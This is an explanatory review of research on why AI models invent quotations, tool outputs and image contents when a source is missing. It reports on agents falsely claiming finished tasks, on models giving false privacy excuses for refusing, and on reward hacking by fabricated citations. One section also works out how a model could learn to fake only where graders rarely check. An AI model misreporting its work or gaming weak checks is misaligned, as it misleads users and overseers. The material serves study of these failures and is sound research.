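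Graders plausibly treat invented quotations differently from wrong answers to factual questions. A factual question in a benchmark comes with an answer key, so a closed-book guess is rewarded for being true. Checking a quotation means opening the source and searching it, and if the grader doesn't do this, an invented quotation can be rewarded for looking right. The user with the scanned PDF suspected something like this, and the research group Transluce has proposed reward-based explanations for false claims by OpenAI's o3 model.

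An invented example shows how much checking it takes to remove the incentive. Suppose that an admission of failure earns 0. A grader who doesn't check accepts a fake quotation with probability 0.6 and gives it 1 point. The grader checks a share c of all replies, always catches a fake when checking, and deducts 1 point for it. A fake then earns on average

0.6 × (1 − c) − c = 0.6 − 1.6c

which is above zero while c is below 0.375. With checks on 10% of replies, a fake earns 0.44 points on average, and with checks on half of them it loses 0.2.

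The checking rate needed to remove the incentive to fake depends on how the grader scores honest admissions and caught fakes. If a caught fake scores 0, as in right-or-wrong grading, faking scores better on average than admitting the source is missing at any checking rate below 100%. If an honest admission earns 0.2 points, checking a quarter of replies is enough to remove the incentive. Checking affects closed-book guesses less, because a guess with an even chance of being true breaks even when the grader checks it. Under the same rules, such a guess never does worse on average than an admission.

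The closest evidence concerns invented references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve versions of open-weight models, taken from successive stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. The post-trained versions included a fabricated citation in an estimated 34% of replies without special instructions and 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. The share was 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

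Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, such as their number, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the final version's output above the pretrained version's in 86% of pairs. A careless grader would thus reward the models that fabricate more, mainly because they cite more.

Other results in the study fit less well. Most of the rise in fabrication had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model imitates example replies and no grader scores its attempts. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions with a real but obscure source, and it did not. He concludes "possibly, but not proven", since ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern, and only an experiment that changes the reward could settle the question. The models also had no documents in their context,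 so they were inventing references from memory rather than misreporting a file.

### A new process, or the same distribution shifted?

If training does reward fake quotations, there is still a good case both for calling them a separate kind of hallucination and for calling them the same kind under stronger prompting.

The case for "no" is that reward only changes the probabilities of continuations. In a common form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the trainer maximises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the original model. If β sets the size of that charge and r(x, y) is the expected reward for reply y in context x, the ideal result is

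P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose that after an error message a model invents a quotation 10% of the time and otherwise admits the failure, and that β is 0.1. If 10% of replies are checked, faking gets a reward of 0.44, so training multiplies the odds of a quotation by e^4.4, or about 81, and the chance of one rises from 10% to 90%. If half of replies are checked, the chance falls from 10% to about 1.5%. In both cases the model still draws its reply from a conditional distribution, and the reward has only changed how often it gives a type of reply it already gave.

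The case for "yes" starts from an ambiguity in this formula. Training could have raised either the weight the model gives to "available" after an error message or the probability that it produces a quotation given "missing". Only the second possibility fits the view that these errors are a separate kind of hallucination, because the model then detects the failure and produces a quotation anyway.

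If graders check some tasks more often than others, training would favour a network that fakes only where checks are rare. Suppose graders check 10% of replies on half of the tasks and 60% on the other half. Faking on every task whose source is missing earns an average of 0.04 points, while faking only on the rarely checked tasks earns 0.22. To do the latter, a network has to detect how likely a check is. To get the most reward overall, it should also register whether it has a real source to copy, because a genuine quotation survives any check. If invention varied with the risk of detection while the evidence about the source stayed constant, it would be hard to explain as a mistaken estimate that the source is available.

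Such a process could earn reward, but that doesn't show that training has produced one. *If Anyone Builds It* says of invented citations that the machinery reinforcement shapes inside the model is "anyone's guess".

### What happens when training rewards reasoning

In *The Reasoning Trap* (October 2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues tested whether training models to reason makes them less reliable with tools. They took 296 tools and wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with the right one. In one task, the user's request named a tool, but the model had none. In the other, the model had only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged whether each reply used a tool that didn't exist or didn't fit.

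| Model | Version | Failures with no tool | Failures with an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard assistant | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Standard assistant | 62.5% | 99.7% |
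| Llama3.1-8B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The failure rate also rose when Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on school mathematics, without tools. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) attributes this to the reward, which never gives credit for declining. A model rewarded only for producing an answer may also produce one when it can't fulfil the request.

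Yin and colleagues think reasoning is the factor most closely associated with the increase, because training with a thinking step raised failures far more than training without one. But part of this difference in failures may reflect how much each version learned. The version without thinking learned much less of its task, and its score on a separate tool-use test rose only from 0.22 to 0.28, while the version with thinking reached 0.45.

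The Qwen2.5-7B version trained to think before calling tools failed 90.2% of the time when it had no tool. Explicitly instructing it not to use tools that the prompt doesn't provide only lowered that rate to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest replies over invented ones lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its score on the tool-use test dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

These failures resemble misreported tool outputs but are not the same. Some replies in the no-tool task invent both a function and its result, which is a false source report. Others may only attempt to call a tool that doesn't exist. In a working system, that call would return an error, which the model could still report honestly. The published rates combine both kinds of reply. The request in this task is also misleading, since a user who names a tool implies that it exists.

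### Do models learn to invent results by predicting them?

A training record for a tool-using model contains the model's own words and the text that tools returned. If developers train on all of it, the model learns to write both. They can avoid this by *masking* the tool results, which means leaving those tokens out of the training loss:

loss = − Σ mₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from a tool. The results stay in the context, so the model can still learn to use them.

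*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends masking the output of outside systems during training so that the model doesn't learn to predict it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that without masking, developers teach a model to "hallucinate the environment", or write what a tool would probably have returned instead of calling the tool. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, says masking also keeps the model from earning reward for memorising the contents of particular databases.

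The guide's warning is plausible, but the closest experiment measured reward, which doesn't show how often the model invented results. *Tool-Star* (2025) removed masking while training a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools through reinforcement learning, and the reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper contrasts this with earlier single-tool work and suggests that feedback from several tools may make training less stable.

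The effect may also be smaller in use, because the surrounding program inserts the real result after a tool call, so a model that has learned to write results normally gets no chance to write one. The habit would matter when the model skips the call, or when the tool returns nothing and the model supplies the missing text in its reply. Masking can't remove the ability entirely, because web pages used in pretraining contain commands followed by their output.

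Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same records, one with masking and one without, and then giving both a tool that returns an empty result. If the unmasked copy invented more results, imitation of tool output would be the cause, without any reward for deceiving a grader. That would support the difference-of-degree view for at least some misreported results.

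## Experiments in which a tool returns nothing usable

Several research groups have made tools fail on purpose and recorded what models then told the user. If the mixture account is right, models should give many more false reports when the failure is hidden in the tool result than when it is explicit.

### With and without an error message

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 requests for exact values held in 16 kinds of fictional internal system, such as a bank's account records or a company's stock list. The accounts and products don't exist, so a model can't know the values from training. The model has to call a tool on its first turn and may call it again on the next two. Every call within a request returns the same unusable result. There are eight types of failure, with 128 requests for each.

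The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted its replies into four classes. Suppose the user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" where the number should be. In an *honest report*, the model gives no balance and says that the result was unreadable. In an *unfaithful refusal*, it also gives no balance but offers a false reason, such as having no access to balances. In a *hedged* reply, it passes the string on with a warning. In a *fabrication*, it gives a value without a warning, either an invented one such as "$4,182.30" or "#Zx!!" itself.

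Sethi and colleagues add up the fabrications and unfaithful refusals and call the total the dishonest rate. The term describes the replies and doesn't require evidence of what the model knew. Their main analysis covers 688 of the requests, 86 for each failure type. It excludes requests for something the tool never claimed to provide, because a refusal that gave that reason would be truthful.

The table gives the dishonest rate under two prompts. The deployment prompt includes an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, and the neutral prompt omits it.

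| What the tool returned | Failure stated? | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | No | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text in place of the value | No | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | No | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A result without the needed field | No | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | No | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | No | 8.1% | 3.5% |
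| Server error | Yes | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Yes | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When the tool result included an error message, none of the 172 replies under the deployment prompt was dishonest. A true rate of nearly 2% could still produce zero dishonest replies by chance, but the gap between signalled and unsignalled failures is far larger than that. The mixture account predicts this gap. The gap fits poorly with the view that models recognise a missing source and report its contents anyway, because an error message is about the clearest sign a model can get, and this model almost always reported the failure honestly when it received one.

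The overall dishonest rate was 10.17% under the neutral prompt, 14.10% under the deployment prompt and 12.06% under a stricter version of the same instruction. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the instruction to rely on the tool may matter little for this model. It seems to matter more for other models, as fabrication under the deployment prompt rose by 17.5 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 in gpt-oss-120b.

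Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, which are software kits for building programs around a model. The dishonest rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, whose prompt contains the strongest demand for a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from single-turn replays over all the requests, whereas the others come from live tool calls, so the test method may explain part of CrewAI's higher rate. None of the nine framework prompts the group read includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

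### Invented values and repeated strings

The mixture account is harder to reconcile with the order of the unsignalled failures. Under the deployment prompt, "[REDACTED]" led to more than five times as many false reports as an empty result. If only the model's estimate of the situation mattered, it should have led to fewer, because "[REDACTED]" shows that the value is missing, while an empty result could also mean that the search worked and found nothing.

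This is probably because the fabrication label includes replies that simply relay what the tool returned. Redacted and corrupted results contain a string where the value should be, and a model may repeat that string, as in "The balance is [REDACTED]". That is a bad answer, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone about the balance.

Sethi and colleagues do not report how many fabrications were relayed and how many were invented, but their rates allow a rough check. Under the deployment prompt, 97 of the 688 replies were dishonest, of which 39 followed a redacted result and 20 a corrupted one. Relay in these two types alone could therefore account for up to 61% of the dishonest replies. A model can also relay outdated values, or may read an empty result as "none", which Sethi and colleagues also count as relay.

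Results that were cut off or lacked the needed field gave the model the least to repeat. After these, 15 of 172 replies were dishonest (8.7%), compared with none of 172 after an error message. So repeating the tool's output probably doesn't fully explain why dishonest replies were more common without an error message, although the model may have passed on a neighbouring field even in these cases. By contrast, the 45.3% for redacted results may include very few inventions.

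Relay is also a rival explanation for part of the contrast. A model that passes on whatever the tool returns, without estimating whether the source is available, would report a server error or "[REDACTED]" in the same way. The judge would call the first reply honest and the second a fabrication. Only one of 5,111 replies in the study passed on a value with a warning, which is roughly what such a habit would produce.

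The judge that labelled the replies belongs to the same family as the main model, and language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. One person checked 30 of the judge's labels and agreed with 94.4% of those on the requests in the main analysis. Thirty replies are too few to show whether a rate of 3.5% is real or a labelling error. The tools were simulated, so the results concern how a model treats a failed call, not how often tools fail in practice.

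### Real files and databases

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models as agents that chose and carried out their own tool calls on a real file system, real databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 multi-step tasks had a second route to the correct answer in case a tool failed. Of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 17.3% ended with the agent asserting a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

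The rate was highest, at 38.3%, when a tool returned degraded data as if the call had succeeded. In one example, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true total was $48,750. The agent invented nothing and added the rows correctly, but it wrongly treated them as complete. In the mixture formula, this is an error in the estimate of the situation.

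Failures still led to fabrication in this experiment even when they were openly stated. The fabrication rate was 15.3% when the system denied access to a file, 14.7% after timeouts and 6.1% when a database was locked. Sethi and colleagues found a rate of 0.0% for their main model after comparable failures.

The design of the tasks may explain much of this difference. After an error, the agents could look elsewhere for the data, and any wrong final value counted as a fabrication, even if it came from a mistake in that second search. The rates for stated failures are therefore better read as an upper limit on how often agents invented results after an error message. The models also differed, with Llama-3.1-8B fabricating in 25.9% of faulted runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%.

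When faults were persistent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that most false answers begin when an agent accepts bad data at first sight. Stopping the models from reasoning in writing raised fabrication by 8.3 percentage points. Yin and colleagues instead saw failures rise with thinking switched on, but their models lacked a suitable tool from the start, so they had no bad data to catch by reasoning.

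*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), a broader test, disturbed four parts of the tool-use process, from the user's request to the running environment, in 15,456 test cases. Here too, disturbed tool output harmed performance most across the seven models.

### Permission to leave a question unanswered

Sethi and colleagues compared three ways of changing the deployment prompt to reduce false reports. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its result lowered the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 4.51%. Keeping the original instruction and adding one to verify lowered it to 6.54%. The most effective change required the model to write a line before its answer declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED", and lowered the rate to 0.87%. It corrected 92 of the 97 dishonest replies and made one honest reply dishonest. Added to CrewAI's prompt, the same text cut the rate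 from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the domains held back for testing.

Sethi and colleagues think the status line works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering. A model told only to check the result is still instructed to answer and has no such alternative. If they are right, many false reports occur because the model lacks this option rather than because it misjudges the situation.

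However, besides naming an option, the added text lists what counts as a failure, including a redacted placeholder and unreadable text, so it explicitly rules out the most common forms of relay. The list may also change the model's estimate by specifying how to read an ambiguous result. The model also has to write the status before the answer. Once "FAILED" is in the context, the model is much less likely to invent a balance, for the same reason that a false "I have opened the file" makes it more likely to invent a quotation. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

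Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" and declined to answer would have scored perfectly. The reported rates do not show how often the status line would lead a model to reject good data.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, separated permission from evidence more cleanly. They asked seven open-weight models how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue service had a planted fault, such as ignoring one of the conditions, and returned a wrong number that looked normal, so the models could not detect the error from the result.

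The program that ran the tool calls could detect the fault with two extra queries. The number of records that meet the last condition plus the number that don't should equal the total without that condition. If it doesn't, the service has not answered the query it was sent, and the program could warn the model or withhold the number.

| What the model received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The wrong number only | 74.0% |
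| Permission to answer "cannot be determined", but no warning | 73.3% |
| A warning that the number had failed the check | 70.1% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% |
| No number, because the program withheld it | 1.7% |

The warning and the permission each had very little effect alone but a large effect together. The mixture formula can describe this if its two situations are redefined as the number being sound and the number being unsound. A warning raises P(unsound | x), but this changes little if P(number | unsound, x) is high, because the model then gives the number anyway. Permission lowers P(number | unsound, x), but this changes little if P(unsound | x) is low. The result is what one would expect if the warning and the permission acted on different factors.

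The models did process the warning. Their stated confidence was 1.00 on runs without a fault and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. These results resemble the case described above with the mixture formula, in which a model has low confidence in its source but reports on it anyway. They are better evidence for that part of the difference-of-kind view than anything in the study by Sethi and colleagues.

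But this is not evidence of a wish to deceive. A short sentence of permission removed most of the wrong answers, which suggests that the models had treated the request for a number as binding. Many replies also disclosed the warning, and the number they gave was one the tool had really returned. The average hides large differences between models. With both warning and permission, wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59%, so permission was not enough for some models.

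The two experiments seem to conflict, because an error message prevented nearly all false reports in one and a warning prevented very few in the other. A plausible reason is that the error message replaced the value, while the warning appeared beside a number that looked valid. Models may respond to a sign of failure mainly when there is nothing else to report.

### False reasons for refusing

A model can also correctly report that a tool returned no usable data but give a false reason. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested this with four models, 12 simulated business tools and 30 ordinary requests. Every tool returned a success code and either an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code, or a record containing only an identifier. Of 480 runs, 396 produced a usable reply. Singh's judge classified 43.2% of these replies as honest, 56.6% as fabrications, and one (0.25%)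 as a refusal that cited a rule or limit nobody had set.

Singh's fabrication rate of 56.6% is four times the overall rate that Sethi and colleagues found, mainly because Singh's label covers more kinds of statement. It includes statements such as "no transactions found" and a reply that only says no profile data is available for the requested ID. Such statements are usually correct when a tool returns a success code and an empty list. The rate therefore measures how often models took an empty result to mean that no data existed, and is a poor measure of how often they made up data.

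Singh then added to the prompt a sentence about protecting privacy and not sharing restricted information. False refusals rose to 15 of 380 replies (3.95%), and nine of the 15 concerned medical records. One reply said that privacy and security protocols prevented access to a patient's allergy history, when in fact the tool had returned nothing usable.

Both theories can explain such replies. The safety wording in the context may have made a privacy excuse a more likely continuation, or the model may have detected that the data was missing and given a false reason for not providing it. A simpler possibility is that a model told not to share confidential information would have refused to read out a medical record even if the tool had returned one. Its stated reason would then be its real one, even if overcautious. The experiment can't exclude this because it had no runs with working tools.

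Sethi and colleagues found few false refusals. Their rates work out to 12 of 688 replies under the neutral prompt and one under the deployment prompt. They also found that a judge could easily mistake a true statement about a tool's limits for a false excuse. On the requests they had excluded, the judge marked ten refusals as unfaithful, and their human annotator confirmed none of them.

### When the tool worked

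Models also misreport usable results, as in Seuros's test with the fake calculator. Soni (2026) ran a similar but larger test, *ToolFailBench*, with 750 tasks that needed a tool and 250 that did not. The tools returned values chosen to differ from what a model would probably remember, such as an unexpected share price. Soni prompted the model to treat the tool's result as the truth, never to replace it with a remembered value, and to report an empty result openly.

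Across 19 models, each model called the tool and then ignored its result in 0.67% to 30.43% of tool tasks. The rate was below 6% for all but the two Llama 3.1 models. Models added invented information to the result less often, in 0.13% to 2.42% of tasks. They failed much more often by not calling the tool at all, in 12% to 29% of tasks.

By a stricter automatic score, models ignored results most often in finance, with a median of 12.24%, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Remembered prices may interfere with the returned ones, though Soni doesn't claim to know where the wrong values came from. If they do, these errors resemble closed-book answers in that both draw on memory.

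The clearest false source reports in Soni's work come from two models that he left out of the ranking. Neither made a valid tool call, yet some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool and then gave a plausible value. The prompt's sample answer began the same way, so the models had been given the form of a sourced answer and filled in the content without a source. This fits the difference-of-degree view well. GLM-4-9B is the better example of the two, because a fault in reading Mistral-7B's output may have caused some of its missing calls.

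In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) collected 48,741 examples of replies to tool results, about half of them with errors. They created most of the errors themselves, for instance by changing the tool result behind a correct answer so that the two no longer agreed. Such examples are useful for training error detectors but cannot show why models misreport results.

They also had four small open-weight models write 9,163 replies. Among 2,155 naturally occurring errors, 32.7% left out information the user needed, 29.8% added unsupported content, and 23.3% referred to actions that no available tool could perform. Only 14.2% contradicted the tool result. If all these errors come from the 9,163 replies, about 3% of the replies contradicted the tool result. Other language models did the labeling, so this figure is approximate.

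Detectors trained on other collections of hallucinations did badly at marking the wrong passages in ToolHACE's replies. The best scored 47 out of 100 on F1, which rewards finding wrong passages and penalises false alarms, while the best detector trained on ToolHACE scored about 79. This gap does not establish that the errors differ in kind, because the collections also differ in format and in what they count as an error. Many tool results are structured data rather than prose, and the older collections have no counterpart to one of ToolHACE's error classes, the reference to an unavailable tool. A detector can fail for these reasons even if the same process inside the model produces all the errors.

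### Claims that a task is finished

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) searched existing records from two sets of tests for agents' false claims about what their tools did, such as reporting a completed refund when none had been made.

The first set, tau2-bench, simulates customer service. It contained 9,876 runs by models from eight families, and 1,730 of those runs failed. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failed runs. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change things, it did so in 3%. In the second set, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in personal apps and record their own success or failure in a database. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent recorded success in 75.8%. This figure excludes two types of agent that always recorded success on finishing.

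Many of these claims may be honest mistakes. A tau2-bench run fails if the database ends in the wrong state, so an agent that processed a real refund for the wrong amount could count as falsely claiming success. Advani identified the claims by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully". A human check of 200 cases confirmed 91.5% of the labels, but the labels do not show whether the agent had any sign that it had failed.

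The AppWorld records bear more closely on that question. Runs with a false "success" typically contained many requests to read data and none that changed anything before the claim of completion. In those runs, the agent's context held no record of the action it claimed to have completed. But a missing record is a weaker sign than an error message, and an agent can easily overlook it after dozens of calls.

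Reasoning did not reliably reduce false claims. In tau2-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking made false claims in 79% of its failed runs, the highest share of any model tested, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest share, at 13%. According to Advani, the Qwen model's reasoning traces contained arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

Advani also asked five language models to judge whether the agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. Judges tended to believe confident closing messages whether or not the agent had succeeded. Similar models can grade agents during training, although these judges were not used that way. A grader with this weakness would often reward a false report of success, as the theory of unchecked quotations requires.

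## Experiments on missing documents and images, and on quotations

After a failed tool call, the context still contains a result, even if it is useless. When a user pastes in a link that the model can't open, or forgets to attach an image, the context may contain only a request that assumes the model has the source.

### Web pages the model never opened

In March 2023 ChatGPT had no access to the web, but many users believed that it did, because it gave convincing answers about pages whose addresses they pasted in. In *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, Willison (2023) made up four addresses on the news site Ars Technica and asked for a summary of each. Two contained absurd headlines, one claiming that Taylor Swift was secretly a panda and the other that she had discovered a new breed of panda. ChatGPT declined to summarise either and called the articles fictional. It also declined a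 third address, dated March 2023, with a headline about Swift arguing for science education, on the grounds that the date was in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT produced a summary, which included a tweet that Swift had supposedly sent about a science teachers' conference.

ChatGPT had read none of the four pages, so it had the same reason to decline each time. Its replies instead varied with how likely each article was to exist. The mixture account predicts this if the wording of an address counts as evidence about the article. The refusals were misleading too, because none gave the real reason, that ChatGPT could not open web pages. Willison shows only one reply per address, so chance may explain part of the pattern. The newer GPT-4 sometimes explained that it had no access to live websites and sometimes invented the page's contents, and he could not find a rule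 for which it would do.

Willison adds that such requests produce text in the style of the outlet named in the address. He suggests comparing an invented *New York Times* story with one from the satirical paper *The Onion*, but shows no results.

ChatGPT later gained a browsing tool, which could fail to fetch a page. In 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of The Verge, asked ChatGPT 4o to summarise one of his own articles, and it invented the summary. Willison points out in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge blocks ChatGPT's browser. It does so in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may not fetch. Willison's note does not record what the browsing tool returned. The model may have ignored an error message, received an empty page, or never called the tool, and in each case it would have had different information about whether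 the article was missing.

### Prompts that refer to absent material

Few-shot prompting gives a model some worked examples before the question. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use the examples in an "Examples" section that the prompt did not contain. They compared scores on eight test sets with and without this instruction. The table gives some of the changes, relative to the score without it.

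| Model | Multiple-choice mathematics (AQuA-RAT) | Common-sense yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | −2.7% | +11.0% | +7.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +33.9% | +3.1% | +1.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.5% | −17.4% | −0.9% |
| Gemini Pro | +38.5% | −24.4% | −64.0% |

Taveekitworachai and colleagues interpret a gain as a sign of hallucination, because the model performs as if it had seen examples. They attribute Gemini Pro's large losses to refusals and show replies in which Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo point out the missing section.

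But they infer hallucination from the scores rather than measuring it directly. PaLM 2 tended to answer multiple-choice questions with a single character, so it described no examples, yet it still improved on most of these tests. Mentioning worked examples may make the prompt look more like material in which correct answers follow. A model can therefore go along with a false premise without making false claims about a source. For the same reason, saying nothing about a missing source is weaker evidence of invention than describing it.

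### Questions about images that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, number plates and handwritten notes. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

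Some of these replies were invented quotations. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, Gemini 3 Pro gave a reminder to check the date on the milk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an apology from someone who was not strong enough. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Each answer had the form the question called for, but its content was arbitrary.

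Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. The answers leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. This bias could come from the training text, since people usually discuss a medical image because something is wrong.

With no image attached, an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models, although evaluators often add such instructions to improve accuracy. Stating in the prompt that there was one attachment also raised the rates sharply, but that statement is false evidence that an image exists. The instruction about visual evidence is closer to what happened on LessWrong, where insisting on actual quotations produced more invented ones, because both demand faithfulness to a source and so presuppose that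 there is one.

Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and they counted every other reply as a mirage. The rates would therefore include any confident general answer that described no image.

Some newer models handle missing images no better than older ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 cases each and counted how often they explicitly acknowledged that an image was missing. The average rate was 9.2%, but three models accounted for 57% of the acknowledgements, and half of the models had a rate of 3.3% or less.

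| Model | Explicitly acknowledged the missing image |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% |

OpenAI's rate roughly tripled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while Google's stayed near 1% and Kimi K3 did worse than Kimi K2.6. Greater capability therefore does not seem to be enough to make models notice a missing image, and the differences between developers suggest that training choices matter more. The three Claude models scored between 0.0% and 3.0%, but their totals include replies blocked by a safety filter, so they are hard to compare with the rest. A low rate also does not show that a model invented an image, because a reply that gives only an answer letter would not mention the image either way.

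Anthropic tests how a model handles missing inputs before releasing it. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview from the system card, the developer's own report on the model. The test has 500 prompts that require tools the model lacks and 500 with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. The summary reports a non-hallucination rate of 84.8% for Mythos Preview. This rate covers missing tools as well as missing context, so it does not show on its own how often the model invented the contents of an attachment.

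*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the behaviour to the usual training objective, which never covers absent or unrelated images. In those cases, a model answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. This fits the mixture formula, with the unseen image as the hidden situation.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trains the model to tell the correct image for a question from incorrect ones, and to decline when the image does not fit. After this training, the model no longer invented answers about blank images. It still made errors when it received a genuine image of the right type that was not the one in question, such as another patient's X-ray, which gives the least evidence that the correct image is missing. It also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

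### A separate mode for missing images?

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage differs from an ordinary hallucination. They say that a model that makes up a reference for an essay adds false details to a real task, while a model that describes an absent image is wrong about what the task is. This distinction is about what a reply assumes, and the same process could still produce both errors.

They also offer evidence for a different process. They gave GPT-5.1 questions from three image benchmarks without the images, under two prompts. One prompt didn't mention the missing image, while the other acknowledged it and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it was lower in 23 and higher in five. They conclude that the model has at least two operating regimes.

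The comparison is confounded because the guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason. Even without this confound, the result would not favour a separate process, since the mixture formula already contains separate regimes for writers who have the image and writers who do not. Accuracy could fall simply because text by people who admit to guessing contains fewer right answers. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism inside the model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for traces of it in the activations.

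GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, compared with 76% when it had them. Unlike an invented quotation, which almost never matches its source, an answer based on an invented image is often right. Even a grader with a complete answer key would reward those correct answers, so training on such questions could teach a model to rely on the text and ignore the image, as Asadi and colleagues suspect.

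### When the document is there but the fact is not

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) gave models documents and asked about entities that appear in none of them, or about details missing from a particular one. Roig generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so that a program could check every answer, and ran 35 open-weight models on more than 172 billion tokens in total. The study's fabrication rate is the error rate on the questions about missing entities and details, so it doesn't measure how often models invent a missing source or miscopy one they were given.

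With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions, and the median model to about 25%. Longer documents usually raised the rate. Even with the best settings for each model, it was higher at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 in 19 of the 26 models that Roig tested at both lengths. In all 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens, the rate was between 0.7 and 62 percentage points higher than at 32,000. All 11 fabricated answers to at least 10% of the questions at 200,000 tokens, but the five best models at 32,000 tokens were not tested at that length.

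The invented text was often the continuation that the model made most probable, so unlucky random draws do not explain these errors. A temperature of zero, at which the program always picks the most probable token, gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 42 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

Roig also found that a model can be good at finding facts but still fabricate answers when the facts are absent. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts contained in a single document, but fabricated answers to 53% of the questions about absent facts.

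*AbsenceBench* (2025) offers a possible reason. It tests whether models can detect text removed from a document. They do this poorly, but do much better when a placeholder marks each gap. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens, has no token to draw on at a gap. Long documents may make the task harder because the model has more text to rule out.

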